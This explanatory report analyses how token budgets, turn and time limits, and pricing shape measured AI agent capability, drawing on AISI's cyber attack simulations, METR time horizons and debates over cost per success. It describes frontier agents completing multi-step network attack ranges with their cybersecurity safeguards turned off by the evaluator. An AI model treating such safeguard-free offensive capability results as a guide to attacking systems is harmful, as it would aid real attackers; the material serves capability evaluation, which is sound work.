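AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

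McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's curve had flattened by 100 million tokens. With five runs of 32 steps each, even one extra step after 50 million tokens would have counted as continued growth, so the runs had evidently finished or become stuck by then. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve passed the same plateau test at a much lower level, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it rather than because few were left.

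AISI has since built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results do not show what ordinary users could do with them.

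When two agents solve a task in every run, they can be compared only on efficiency. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If any unfinished runs were left out because the agent got stuck, its success rate would look too high.

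### Choosing the largest budget

The right token budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Testing what a well-funded attacker could do requires a very large budget, while a small one can be more informative about what someone with little money could do. When comparing models from different generations, the evaluator should test them all over the same wide range of budgets, because a budget that suits an older model may stop a newer one partway through its work.

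Budgets can also become outdated. In OpenAI's PaperBench, agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. In the original comparison, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the agents' shorter limit was perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when the best models stopped improving after a few hours.

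AISI is working on a way to define the smallest informative token budget for a model, by checking whether the model still solves more tasks as the budget grows. An evaluator could run the hardest tasks a few times each with a very large budget. If the model solves new tasks with each further doubling, the limit is too low. The time humans take on the tasks gives a rough starting point for the budget, since longer tasks tend to need more tokens.

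A single run with a large token budget can be inexpensive. In AISI's tests with Irregular, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 per run, running each of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550 per model.

The cost rises quickly if the evaluator wants to follow a curve that keeps climbing. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 10 points would require a budget of about 180 million tokens.

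Evaluators can pay for longer runs by repeating each task fewer times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating tasks once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on three public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. The savings could be smaller for long agent tasks if the evaluator had planned only a few runs. Measuring rare successes also takes more runs, and the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

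### Plateaus that come from the test setup

A flat curve may mean that the agent can't use more tokens, or that something in the test stopped it from using them. The first thing to check is how the failed runs ended. If many used the whole budget, more tokens might have helped. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) therefore treats such runs as unfinished instead of failed when it estimates how many steps a task needs. If the runs ended for other reasons, a larger token budget won't change the result.

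In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, most failed runs ended because the agent kept giving equivalent answers. With feedback, this accounted for 92% of failures on Humanity's Last Exam and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench it accounted for 61%, and the other 39% ran out of tokens, which is consistent with that benchmark's curve still rising. Since a run that has ended can't succeed later, ending runs for repeated answers helps create some of the plateaus. The curves can't show whether the agents would have stayed stuck if the runs had continued.

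A limit on turns can also flatten a curve. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro stop agents after 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to about 473,000 to 16 million tokens. Five times as many turns allow about 34 times as many tokens, mainly because the agent rereads a growing record at every call. An agent with a 50-turn limit and a 10-million-token budget would usually reach the turn limit first, so its curve would be flat over most of the token range.

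Time limits have a similar effect, and they also penalize agents whose provider is slow. McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single model call took more than 90 minutes. They stopped individual tool calls after 180 seconds, though the agent could then continue. If a task needs a longer calculation, an agent that can't break it up or run it in the background may fail no matter how many tokens it has.

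An evaluator can check whether the scaffold is responsible by rerunning a sample of the failed tasks with a different scaffold or by splitting the same budget among several runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, most models had reached a plateau in single runs without feedback, yet ten short runs solved far more questions than one long run. Context management can make a similar difference. In the BrowseComp tests, agents that would have given up kept searching when the scaffold shortened their record.

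Outsiders can rarely make these checks. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 69% didn't state a token budget, 77% didn't state a time limit and 93% didn't state a limit on turns. More than half didn't say how many times the agent attempted each task.

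## Estimating a human-time horizon at a stated token budget

An evaluator can estimate a human-time horizon for each token budget if they know how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a budget 20 times larger made the best agents' horizon about seven times longer. In METR's software tests, the gains were much smaller at the upper end of its budgets.

### How a token cap changes the fitted horizon

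The evaluator picks a token cap, counts every run that had not succeeded by that point as a failure, and refits the logistic curve. The human time for each task stays the same, so only the successes and failures change.

In the example below, a hypothetical agent attempts eight tasks once each, with a limit of 50 million tokens.

| Human time | What happened in the run | Result at 2.5 million | Result at 50 million |
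|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Solved after 200,000 tokens | Success | Success |
| 30 minutes | Solved after 700,000 | Success | Success |
| 1 hour | Solved after 4 million | Failure | Success |
| 2 hours | Solved after 2 million | Success | Success |
| 4 hours | Solved after 9 million | Failure | Success |
| 8 hours | Gave up after 12 million | Failure | Failure |
| 16 hours | Solved after 35 million | Failure | Success |
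| 32 hours | Still working at 50 million | Failure | Failure |
| **50% horizon** | | **84 minutes** | **12 hours** |
| **80% horizon** | | **39 minutes** | **5.3 hours** |

The smaller cap turns three successes into failures. Long tasks are more likely to be cut off because they tend to need more tokens, although here the agent fails a one-hour task and still solves a two-hour one. If the evaluator had actually stopped the runs at 2.5 million tokens, the log would show five failures that all ended at the cap. The evaluator couldn't tell from the log that, with more tokens, the agent would have solved three of those tasks and given up on a fourth.

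The fit also needs some failures on long tasks to estimate the horizon. If the agent had solved the 32-hour task just before the limit, its 50% horizon at 50 million tokens would jump from 12 hours to about 180. If it had solved the 8-hour task too, it would have no failures, and the curve would have no finite horizon. A real suite has many more tasks, so one run matters less, but the same problem arises when an agent solves nearly all of the longest ones.

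A different problem arises if the agent solves every task up to four hours and none of the longer ones, which start at eight hours. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical drop, which could lie anywhere between four and eight hours. Evaluators can get a single answer by penalizing steep slopes, but the penalty affects the horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes such a penalty, which METR applied by mistake until March 2026. It made every curve slightly too shallow and generally made 80% horizons too short. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

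### AISI's cyber horizons at two budgets

AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its cyber suite and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports horizons at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens.

In July 2026, AISI published horizons for the same kind of task at token caps of 2.5 million and 50 million, using a penalized logistic fit. For the best models of the time, the larger cap raised the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

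The research firm Lyptus Research found a similar effect in a separate study that used METR's method and tested ten professional security experts. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, two measurements are enough to calculate the exponent:

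$$a = \frac{\ln(h_2/h_1)}{\ln(B_2/B_1)}$$

Here *h₁* and *h₂* are the horizons at budgets *B₁* and *B₂*.

| Agent | Budget, in tokens | Horizon | Exponent *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier in AISI's tests (80%) | 2.5 million to 50 million | 2 hours to 14 hours | 0.65 |
| One recent model in AISI's tests (80%) | 2.5 million to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex in Lyptus's tests (50%) | 2 million to 10 million | 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours | 0.76 |

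With an exponent of 0.60 to 0.65, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by 52% to 57%, and doubling the horizon takes about three times as many tokens. But two points can't show that the growth follows a power law. The horizon might rise quickly up to 10 million tokens and then level off, and the calculation would still give the same exponent.

These gains are smaller than expected from AISI's relation between tokens and human time, which has an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, a budget 20 times larger would let them complete tasks 20 to 72 times longer. The actual increase was six- or sevenfold. Agents therefore probably fail many of the longer tasks for other reasons, such as missing the weakness altogether. Tasks of the same length also vary widely in the tokens they need, so agents can complete some long tasks even under a small cap.

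AISI reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview, with only 2.5 million tokens, solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. The sixth task fits AISI's explanation that caps cut off the longest tasks first, but the other five do not. If the two-hour frontier horizon comes from either of these models, it must reflect failures on shorter tasks, possibly along with a penalty that kept the curve shallow.

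The 14-hour figure is especially uncertain because, as of May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours. AISI therefore seems to have extended the curve beyond its data to the point where success would fall to 80%. METR is more cautious and labels horizons above 16 hours unreliable, even though some of its tasks are longer. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is better evidence of the budget's effect, since both values are well within the range of task lengths.

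The shape of the fitted curve is unlikely to explain a gain this large. When METR tried other reasonable curves on its results for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Opus 4.6 was the model most sensitive to the choice of curve, because it was closest to the limit of METR's task suite.

Even so, the exponent probably depends on an agent's starting horizon. If cyber tasks share the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's software data, a small improvement in an agent's success rate can lengthen its horizon a lot within that range but much less above it.

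### The trend at a larger budget

The token cap also affects how fast horizons appear to grow. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% cyber horizon at a cap of 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Estimates that left out any one model ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. In July, AISI reported that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

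A trend that is 60% steeper has 1.6 times as many doublings in the same period. The 60% figure compares the two budgets over the year to July 2026, so the doubling time at the larger budget is the doubling time at 2.5 million tokens for that same year, divided by 1.6. Dividing the 4.7-month estimate by 1.6 gives 2.9 months, but this calculation is unsound because the estimate covers different models. It starts in late 2024 and ends before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than that trend predicted.

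The estimated doubling time can depend heavily on the period chosen, even with the same task suite and method. METR estimated that software horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, but every 89 days since 2024. As AISI added models, its estimate fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

If the doubling time over the past year had been four months at the 2.5-million-token cap, it would have been 2.5 months at the 50-million-token cap. Over twelve months, the horizon would have grown 8-fold at the smaller cap and about 28-fold at the larger one, so the ratio between the two horizons would have grown by a factor of 3.5. That ratio is now about seven at the frontier, so the best model of a year earlier would have had a horizon only about twice as long at the larger cap as at the smaller one. This would be consistent with AISI's finding that older models soon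 stopped benefiting from extra tokens.

A low token cap can also reveal progress that a high cap misses. If a new model solves the same tasks with a quarter of the tokens, its horizon at 2.5 million tokens can rise a lot while its horizon at 50 million hardly changes. The trend at a low cap therefore reflects both the ability to solve harder tasks and the ability to solve tasks with fewer tokens. On AISI's cyber tasks, newer models improved in both ways. The steeper trend at 50 million tokens suggests that their gains in solving harder tasks, and in solving tasks more reliably, at large budgets outweighed their gains from using fewer tokens.

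AISI also compared its 4.7-month doubling time with METR's results for software, which imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI used a small token cap, whereas METR aims for ample budgets. If AISI had used a budget of 50 million tokens throughout, its trend would probably have been faster than METR's.

### METR's checks for a plateau

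METR aims for token budgets at which performance levels off, so a single horizon can describe an agent fairly well. METR's most informative published check of this is for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. METR gave the model 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest budget until then, and recalculated the horizon at each lower token budget, counting unfinished runs as failures.

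The horizon kept rising with more tokens, but only modestly beyond 5 million. At the full budget, the 50% horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes and the 80% horizon about 30 minutes. METR concluded that larger budgets were unlikely to improve the performance of this model or the others on its chart.

For some models, the horizon jumped just before the end of the budget because METR's scaffold reminds an agent to submit its solution when it is about to run out of tokens. Suppose an agent has a working program after 4 million tokens but keeps testing and polishing it until the reminder arrives at 31 million. The run counts as a failure on the chart at every budget below 31 million, even though the program already worked at 4 million.

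With a real limit of 5 million tokens, the reminder would have come sooner and the agent might have submitted the same program. The chart can therefore understate what an agent could do with a small budget, and the jump doesn't necessarily mean that the last few million tokens helped. To measure the effect of a smaller budget, an evaluator would have to run the agent again with a lower limit.

The late jump supports METR's conclusion that the extra tokens added little, since part of the apparent gain comes from when agents submitted. But it also means that the horizon read off at 2 million tokens may not be what the agent would have achieved with that budget.

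METR's warning about comparing token use between models applies to this chart, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's interface added tokens to every action. A model whose curve rises later than another's isn't necessarily less efficient. If every action used twice as many tokens, the model would take the same steps and reach the same horizon, but its whole curve would shift to the right. The chart is more useful for judging whether each model had reached a plateau.

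METR has continued to check budgets in 2026, and its March list of the main sources of uncertainty doesn't include the token budget. The largest source was the choice of tasks, which often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. For example, leaving out the suite's public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 7.

A token budget that is sufficient for one task suite may be too small for another. The much longer tasks behind Kinniment and colleagues' November results are likely to need more tokens. At 1.5 million tokens per human hour, the minimum rate for The Last Ones, a 40-hour task would take around 60 million. A budget of 32 million, which was ample for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would end that run about halfway through.

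### The case for a small cap and the case for a large one

AISI now argues for large token budgets because it expects that evaluators who set a small cap will underestimate agents, especially the newest ones. A government that relied on the 2.5-million-token results might conclude that an agent could reliably do two hours of an expert attacker's work, when it could do a full day's work with more tokens. Attackers aren't bound by the evaluator's cap, and tokens tend to get cheaper over time.

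Two months earlier, AISI had defended the 2.5-million-token cap while acknowledging that the cap understated what models could do. AISI kept it so that results would be comparable with those of older models, which it had tested with the same limit. Also, without a cap, the best models solved so many of the tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

The cap kept the suite usable by making it harder, but it also changed what the horizon measured. An uncapped horizon is meant to show where tasks become too difficult for an agent. When the cap causes most of the failures, the horizon instead shows how much the agent can get done with a fixed number of tokens. This is still useful for comparing models at the same budget, but it is a poor guide to what they can do with a larger one.

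AISI published horizons at 50 million tokens in July, so the calculation was still possible for at least some models at large budgets. But the frontier estimate at that budget is longer than the longest task AISI had described in May, a problem the small cap had helped it avoid. Adding longer and harder tasks, as METR has done for software, is a better solution than a small cap.

Until a suite has enough of these tasks, evaluators can publish horizons at several token budgets and give a lower bound when an agent solves nearly every task. They should also report the share of failures at each task length in which the agent reached the token cap, because a cap that mostly stops runs on longer tasks probably makes the estimated horizon too low.

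AISI's own description of a result is a good model for stating a capped horizon. It gives the agent, the budget, the success rate and the human time, and limits the claim to tasks similar to those in AISI's suite. A reader who sees only "a 16-minute horizon" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could easily compare it with one of METR's 50% horizons, which would be misleading because the two differ in success rate, budget and kind of task.

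### Why AISI and METR see different effects

Part of the difference comes from the budgets they compare. AISI's range starts at 2.5 million tokens, while METR's remark about modest gains applies only beyond 5 million. But this can't explain all of it. With AISI's exponents, going from 5 million to 32 million tokens would roughly triple the horizon. That would put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at only about 50 minutes at 5 million tokens, and METR is unlikely to have called such an increase modest.

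AISI's results also include newer models, released up to April 2026, whereas METR's chart stops with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to AISI's study with Irregular, that model came out just as models were becoming much better at using large token budgets. METR's chart may therefore cover the end of a period in which extra tokens did little, at least on cyber tasks.

Differences between cyber and software work are also a plausible cause. An agent looking for a hidden piece of text has clearly not succeeded until it finds the text, so it has a reason to keep trying new approaches. An agent writing software can mistake a faulty program for a correct one and submit it, after which any remaining tokens are useless. AISI suggests that larger budgets help most when agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. Software agents can run their own tests, but these may miss errors that the evaluator's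 tests catch.

AISI noted in March that METR's results suggest the gains from large budgets may not extend to all software tasks. AISI's later tests are consistent with this: agents were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens but had nearly stopped improving on SWE-Bench Pro by 30 million. The effect of a larger budget can therefore vary as much within software as between software and cybersecurity, and how much it changes METR's horizon estimates will depend on METR's mix of tasks.

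The scaffolds and token counts add further uncertainty. AISI's 50-million-token runs used compaction, whereas METR's compaction scaffold did worse than its usual one. Because of the extra tokens per action, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 5 million tokens in METR's tests may correspond to fewer in AISI's. The model would then have stopped gaining much at an even smaller budget than the chart suggests, which would make the disagreement larger.

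Another difference is that AISI reports 80% horizons, while METR's chart shows 50% horizons. A larger budget can shift the two horizons by different amounts if it changes the slope of the curve. Both rose about eightfold in the eight-task example, but if an agent improved only on its longest tasks, its 50% horizon could rise much more than its 80% horizon.

To separate these causes, an evaluator would have to run the same recent models on both suites, with the same scaffold and token-counting method, and fit both horizons at each cap. AISI may already have part of the data in the METR runs it used to relate tokens to human time. It could apply the same caps to those runs and check whether the software horizons also grow with the budget. But the runs include no model released after December 2025, so the results would not show whether METR's plateau has moved for the newest agents.

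## Pricing an agent's work per task and per human hour

A larger token budget can lengthen an agent's horizon, but the extra tokens cost money, and at some point a person would do the work for less. To find that point, an evaluator has to price the tokens, including those used in failed attempts.

### From tokens to dollars

Providers charge different prices for uncached input, cached input and output, so the cost of one attempt is

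$$C = p_u U + p_c K + p_o O + F$$

Here *U*, *K* and *O* are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, each multiplied by its price. *F* covers any other charges, such as fees for a search tool.

Suppose a provider charges $5 per million uncached input tokens, $0.50 per million cached ones and $30 per million output tokens. With perfect caching, the 100-call run costs $1.04 for uncached input, $5.35 for cached input and $1.50 for output, or $7.89 in total. Without caching, it costs $56. With caching, extending the run to 200 calls raises the cost to about $26, while compacting the record of the 100-call run lowers it to $6.10.

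An evaluator who knows only the total number of tokens can get the cost badly wrong. Pricing all 10.95 million tokens halfway between the input and output rates gives $192, about 24 times the true cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) could ignore cached tokens when they priced a test of science questions, because the test involved so few. For SWE-bench Verified, cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost, and the researchers used current cache prices because they had no record of past ones.

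### Cost per success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, account for failed attempts by dividing the average cost of an attempt, *C*, by the chance that it succeeds, *R*:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{C}{R}$$

If attempts are independent, an agent with success rate *R* needs 1/*R* attempts on average to get one success. An agent that costs $8 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time therefore costs $20 per success. One that costs $15 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs less per success, $16.67, even though each attempt costs more.

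Checking the results widens the gap. If a developer who earns $120 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, every attempt costs another $10. The cost per success rises to $45 for the first agent and about $28 for the second.

These are averages, and a user can be unlucky. An agent with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that two agents with the same cost per success can carry quite different risks.

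They also include a human expert as an alternative to the models, and assume the expert is always right. For each problem they take whichever is cheaper, the model or the expert, so a problem the model never solves costs as much as the expert does. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the average cost was $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini. The cost with Llama was higher, even though its tokens were cheap, because most of the problems went to the expert.

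### When the formula fails

Attempts at the same task are often far from independent. Suppose an agent costs $8 per attempt. It always solves a third of its tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, much like GPT-5 near its 50% horizon. Its overall success rate is 50%, so dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives $16 per success. If attempts were independent, four per task would be expected to solve 94% of the tasks.

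Averaging success rates across tasks can understate the cost of a success. Suppose an agent costs $8 per attempt and always solves one third of the tasks, solves another third half the time, and never solves the rest. Dividing $8 by its average success rate of 50% gives $16 per success. But if the user allows up to four attempts per task and stops after the first success, the agent solves only 65% of the tasks, at about $28 per success. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by calculating the cost per success for each task separately, which gives $8, $16 and infinity for the three groups.

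The formula also assumes that the user can recognize a success. Erol and colleagues show how this can fail on multiple-choice questions by having Llama-3.1-8B pick answers at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Because a random guess is almost free and is right about a quarter of the time, the average cost per correct answer was $0.0002. The best model that wasn't guessing at random cost $8.07 per question, mostly because of the questions it left to the expert.

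The random answers are useless because only someone who already knows the right answer could pick it out. Erol and colleagues suggest shuffling the options and requiring the same answer each time, requiring several successes in a row, or charging for failures. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to detect.

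### How the budget affects cost per success

AISI and Irregular measured the cost per success on difficult cyber tasks at a range of budgets, and found that it fell and then rose as the budget grew. An agent with a very small budget rarely succeeds, so each success is expensive, while an agent with a very large budget keeps spending money on runs that went wrong much earlier.

A made-up example with ten attempts at one task shows the same pattern. Four attempts succeed, after 4, 5, 6 and 8 million tokens. A fifth succeeds after 30 million, and the other five fail. Tokens cost $1 per million on average.

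| Token budget | Successes | Total spending | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0 | $30 | – |
| 4 million | 1 | $40 | $40 |
| 8 million | 4 | $71 | $18 |
| 30 million | 5 | $203 | $41 |
| 50 million | 5 | $303 | $61 |

A budget of 8 million tokens gives the most successes for the money, but it is a poor test of what the agent can do because it misses the late success. On some of AISI's tasks every success came late, so the cheapest budget could make a solvable task look impossible.

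In Irregular's tests, the average attempt cost less than $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few hard tasks cost close to $100.

Paying for more work within each attempt doesn't always lower the cost per success either. Erol and colleagues had models answer each question three or four times and used the most common answer, but this saved no money on any of their six sets of questions. Having the models revise their own answers helped on two of the six. The models date from 2024 and answered single questions, so agents might benefit more.

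### Ord's reading of METR's cost chart

If newer agents reach longer horizons only by spending much more, they could become less competitive with people as they improve. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He pointed out that over seven years, the number of parameters in AI models had grown about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Models had also become much more efficient, but Ord thought it plausible that the cost of reaching the longest horizons was still growing exponentially.

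Ord asked METR for its costs, but METR said its total spending wouldn't answer the question because it sometimes spends many times more than an agent needs to reach its plateau.

Ord turned instead to a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5. The chart shows the 50% horizon each agent reaches when METR counts a run as a failure unless it finishes within a given cost. Ord divided that cost limit, *B*, by the horizon, *h*, to get an hourly cost:

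$$r(B) = \frac{B}{h(B)}$$

The hours are hours of human work, not running time. Ord defines the agent's sweet spot as the point where this hourly cost is lowest. Below it, raising the budget by 1% lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and above it by less than 1%. Ord also defines a saturation point, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He chose that threshold to mark roughly where the plateau begins, and admits it is somewhat arbitrary.

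| | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost elsewhere on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | – |
| Skilled person | $120 | about the same for longer tasks |

GPT-5's spending limit per task had to rise about 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, for its horizon to grow less than threefold, from 45 minutes to two hours.

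Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, the METR trend partly reflects growing spending, and practical uses of agents will increasingly lag behind it.

The highest figures are also the least certain. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of o1, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. A later METR chart, in tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Ord also had data for only a few models and did not plot hourly cost against release date. In a later discussion, he said the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

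### Evidence that long tasks stay cheap

A 2026 online reply to Ord reached the opposite conclusion. It used METR's public data on individual runs to calculate a cost ratio, the agent's inference cost on a task divided by the cost of paying a person to do it.

For each model, the critic selected successful runs on tasks close in length to the model's 50% horizon. For recent frontier models, these runs typically cost about 3% of the human price, and this share had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. An agent's longer successes also didn't cost a larger share of the human price than its shorter ones. GPT-5's median cost for a successful run on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29.

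The critic also estimated cost-capped horizons, which count a success only if it costs less than a set fraction of the human price. The calculation multiplies two fitted curves:

$$P(\text{success within cap}) = P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{cost within cap} \mid \text{success})$$

The cost-capped horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least one half. Since 2024, it had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the critic set no cap or a cap as low as 1/32 of the human cost. On this evidence, agents were completing longer tasks for about the same share of what a person would charge, and any extra spending would extend their horizons.

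### Why the two hourly costs differ

The critic mainly objects that Ord divides the cost limit applied to every task by a horizon shorter than many of those tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon still solves some eight-hour tasks, and these successes help lengthen the fitted horizon. The cost limit has to be high enough to pay for these longer tasks, even though a typical two-hour task costs much less.

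Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths. It solves nine of the 30-minute tasks, seven of the one-hour tasks, five of the two-hour tasks, three of the four-hour tasks and one of the eight-hour tasks. Every success costs $3 per hour of human work, so a two-hour task costs $6 and an eight-hour task $24. The table shows the fitted horizon at different cost limits.

| Limit per task | 50% horizon | Limit divided by horizon | Actual cost per human hour |
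|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 1 hour 4 minutes | $2.80 | $3 |
| $6 | 1 hour 30 minutes | $4.00 | $3 |
| $12 | 1 hour 51 minutes | $6.50 | $3 |
| $24 | 2 hours | $12.00 | $3 |

The hourly cost calculated by Ord's method more than quadruples as the dollar limit rises, although each hour of successful work costs the same. Raising the limit from $12 to $24 adds only nine minutes to the horizon because it allows just one more success. The curve flattens even though the agent is no less efficient on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

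The critic applied a version of Ord's method to the newer data and got hourly costs of $5 to $59, or 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models could create a false trend or hide a real one.

But the objection explains only part of the gap for GPT-5. Ord's figures imply a limit of about $240 for a two-hour horizon. In the critic's data, a limit of a little over $10, about eight times the $1.29 cost of a typical success, was enough for a horizon of between one and two hours. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from METR's rough prices for OpenAI's models and from its newer horizon estimates, which gave GPT-5 a longer horizon overall.

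### How far to trust the 3% figure

The 3% figure covers only successful runs, and a buyer pays for the failures too. If a success costs *C_s* on average and a failure costs *C_f*, then

$$\text{cost per success} = C_s + \frac{1-R}{R}\,C_f$$

At the 50% horizon, an agent fails on average once for every success, so each success costs as much as one successful attempt plus one failed attempt. If both attempts cost 3% of the human price, each success costs 6%. If a failed attempt costs five times as much as a successful one, each success costs 18%.

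In the example above, suppose every failed run continues until it reaches the limit. With a limit of $24, each success on a two-hour task costs $30 ($6 for the successful run and $24 for a failed one), or $15 per human hour, which is even more than Ord's method gives. A limit of $6 would keep all the successes on two-hour tasks and cut the cost to $6 per human hour. But the buyer would need to know in advance that the task would take a human two hours, or have some other way to stop failing runs early.

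The critic repeated the analysis with failed runs included. The typical cost rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but there was still no upward trend. This is the reply's best evidence that the result doesn't depend on excluding failures, though it covers the typical cost per attempt, not the cost per success.

Counting only successes also favors tasks that suit the agent. If an agent solves only the half of the two-hour tasks that need the fewest tokens, its cost ratio will be low, but the other half might be far more expensive even for an agent that could solve them. The critic acknowledges this problem and checked tasks near each model's 80% horizon, where the model solves most of them. The models' work on those tasks still cost much less than human work, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive.

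The prices are also rough. METR's data give one token total for each run, so the critic multiplied it by the average of the model's input and output prices. The results matched the exact costs METR had recorded for a few runs. But for the 100-call run, this method overstates the cost more than twentyfold if the token total includes every rereading of cached text, and gives about $3.70, less than half the true cost, if the total leaves rereading out.

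Longer runs involve more rereading, so the error in the trend depends on whether the totals include it. If they do, the method increasingly overstates the cost of newer agents, and their true cost ratios may even be falling. If they don't, the method could miss a real increase. The critic also took prices from the marketplace OpenRouter, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost twice as much as it did directly from Anthropic.

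METR used different scaffolds for different models, which also affects costs. But this could hide a steep rise in the cost ratio only if later scaffolds became cheaper about as fast as the models became more expensive. A twofold cost difference between scaffolds could change one model's position, but it is unlikely to explain a flat trend over horizons that grew from minutes to hours.

The result at the strictest cap deserves more caution because that cap, 1/32 (3.1%) of the human cost, is close to the typical cost ratio of recent models. If 90% of an agent's successes at every task length fit within the cap, its horizon shrinks by about a quarter on a curve with METR's average slope. If only half fit, the agent has no cost-capped horizon, because even a task it always solved would have only a 50% chance of being solved within the cap. The critic notes that strict caps removed some models,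 so the trend at 1/32 describes the cheaper models that remained.

A later result suggests that the ratio can stay low for much longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly for $251, a job that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At $120 an hour and 40 hours a week, the agent cost between 0.3% and 2.6% as much as the engineer would. But this is also a selected success, and the human time is an estimate.

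For many tasks, people's time will cost more than the tokens. Suppose checking each attempt takes a person 10% of the time needed to do the task. At a 50% success rate, checking adds 20% of the human cost to each success, several times the agent's cost at a ratio of 3%. METR adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can hand over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take longer to fix.

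### Larger tasks or more spending per hour

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) separates using more tokens because a task is larger from using more tokens on the same task. This distinction applies to costs too. If an agent completes a task twice as long at twice the cost, its cost as a fraction of the human price hasn't changed, and the same kind of progress can continue. If it can complete the longer task only at a larger fraction of the human price, the gain can't be repeated for long, because the agent will eventually cost as much as a person.

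Greenblatt expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do, and then much faster as the agent nears the limit of its ability. With a better model, costs stay proportional for longer tasks. Greenblatt thought that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in the post use invented data, so they illustrate this relationship but are not evidence for it.

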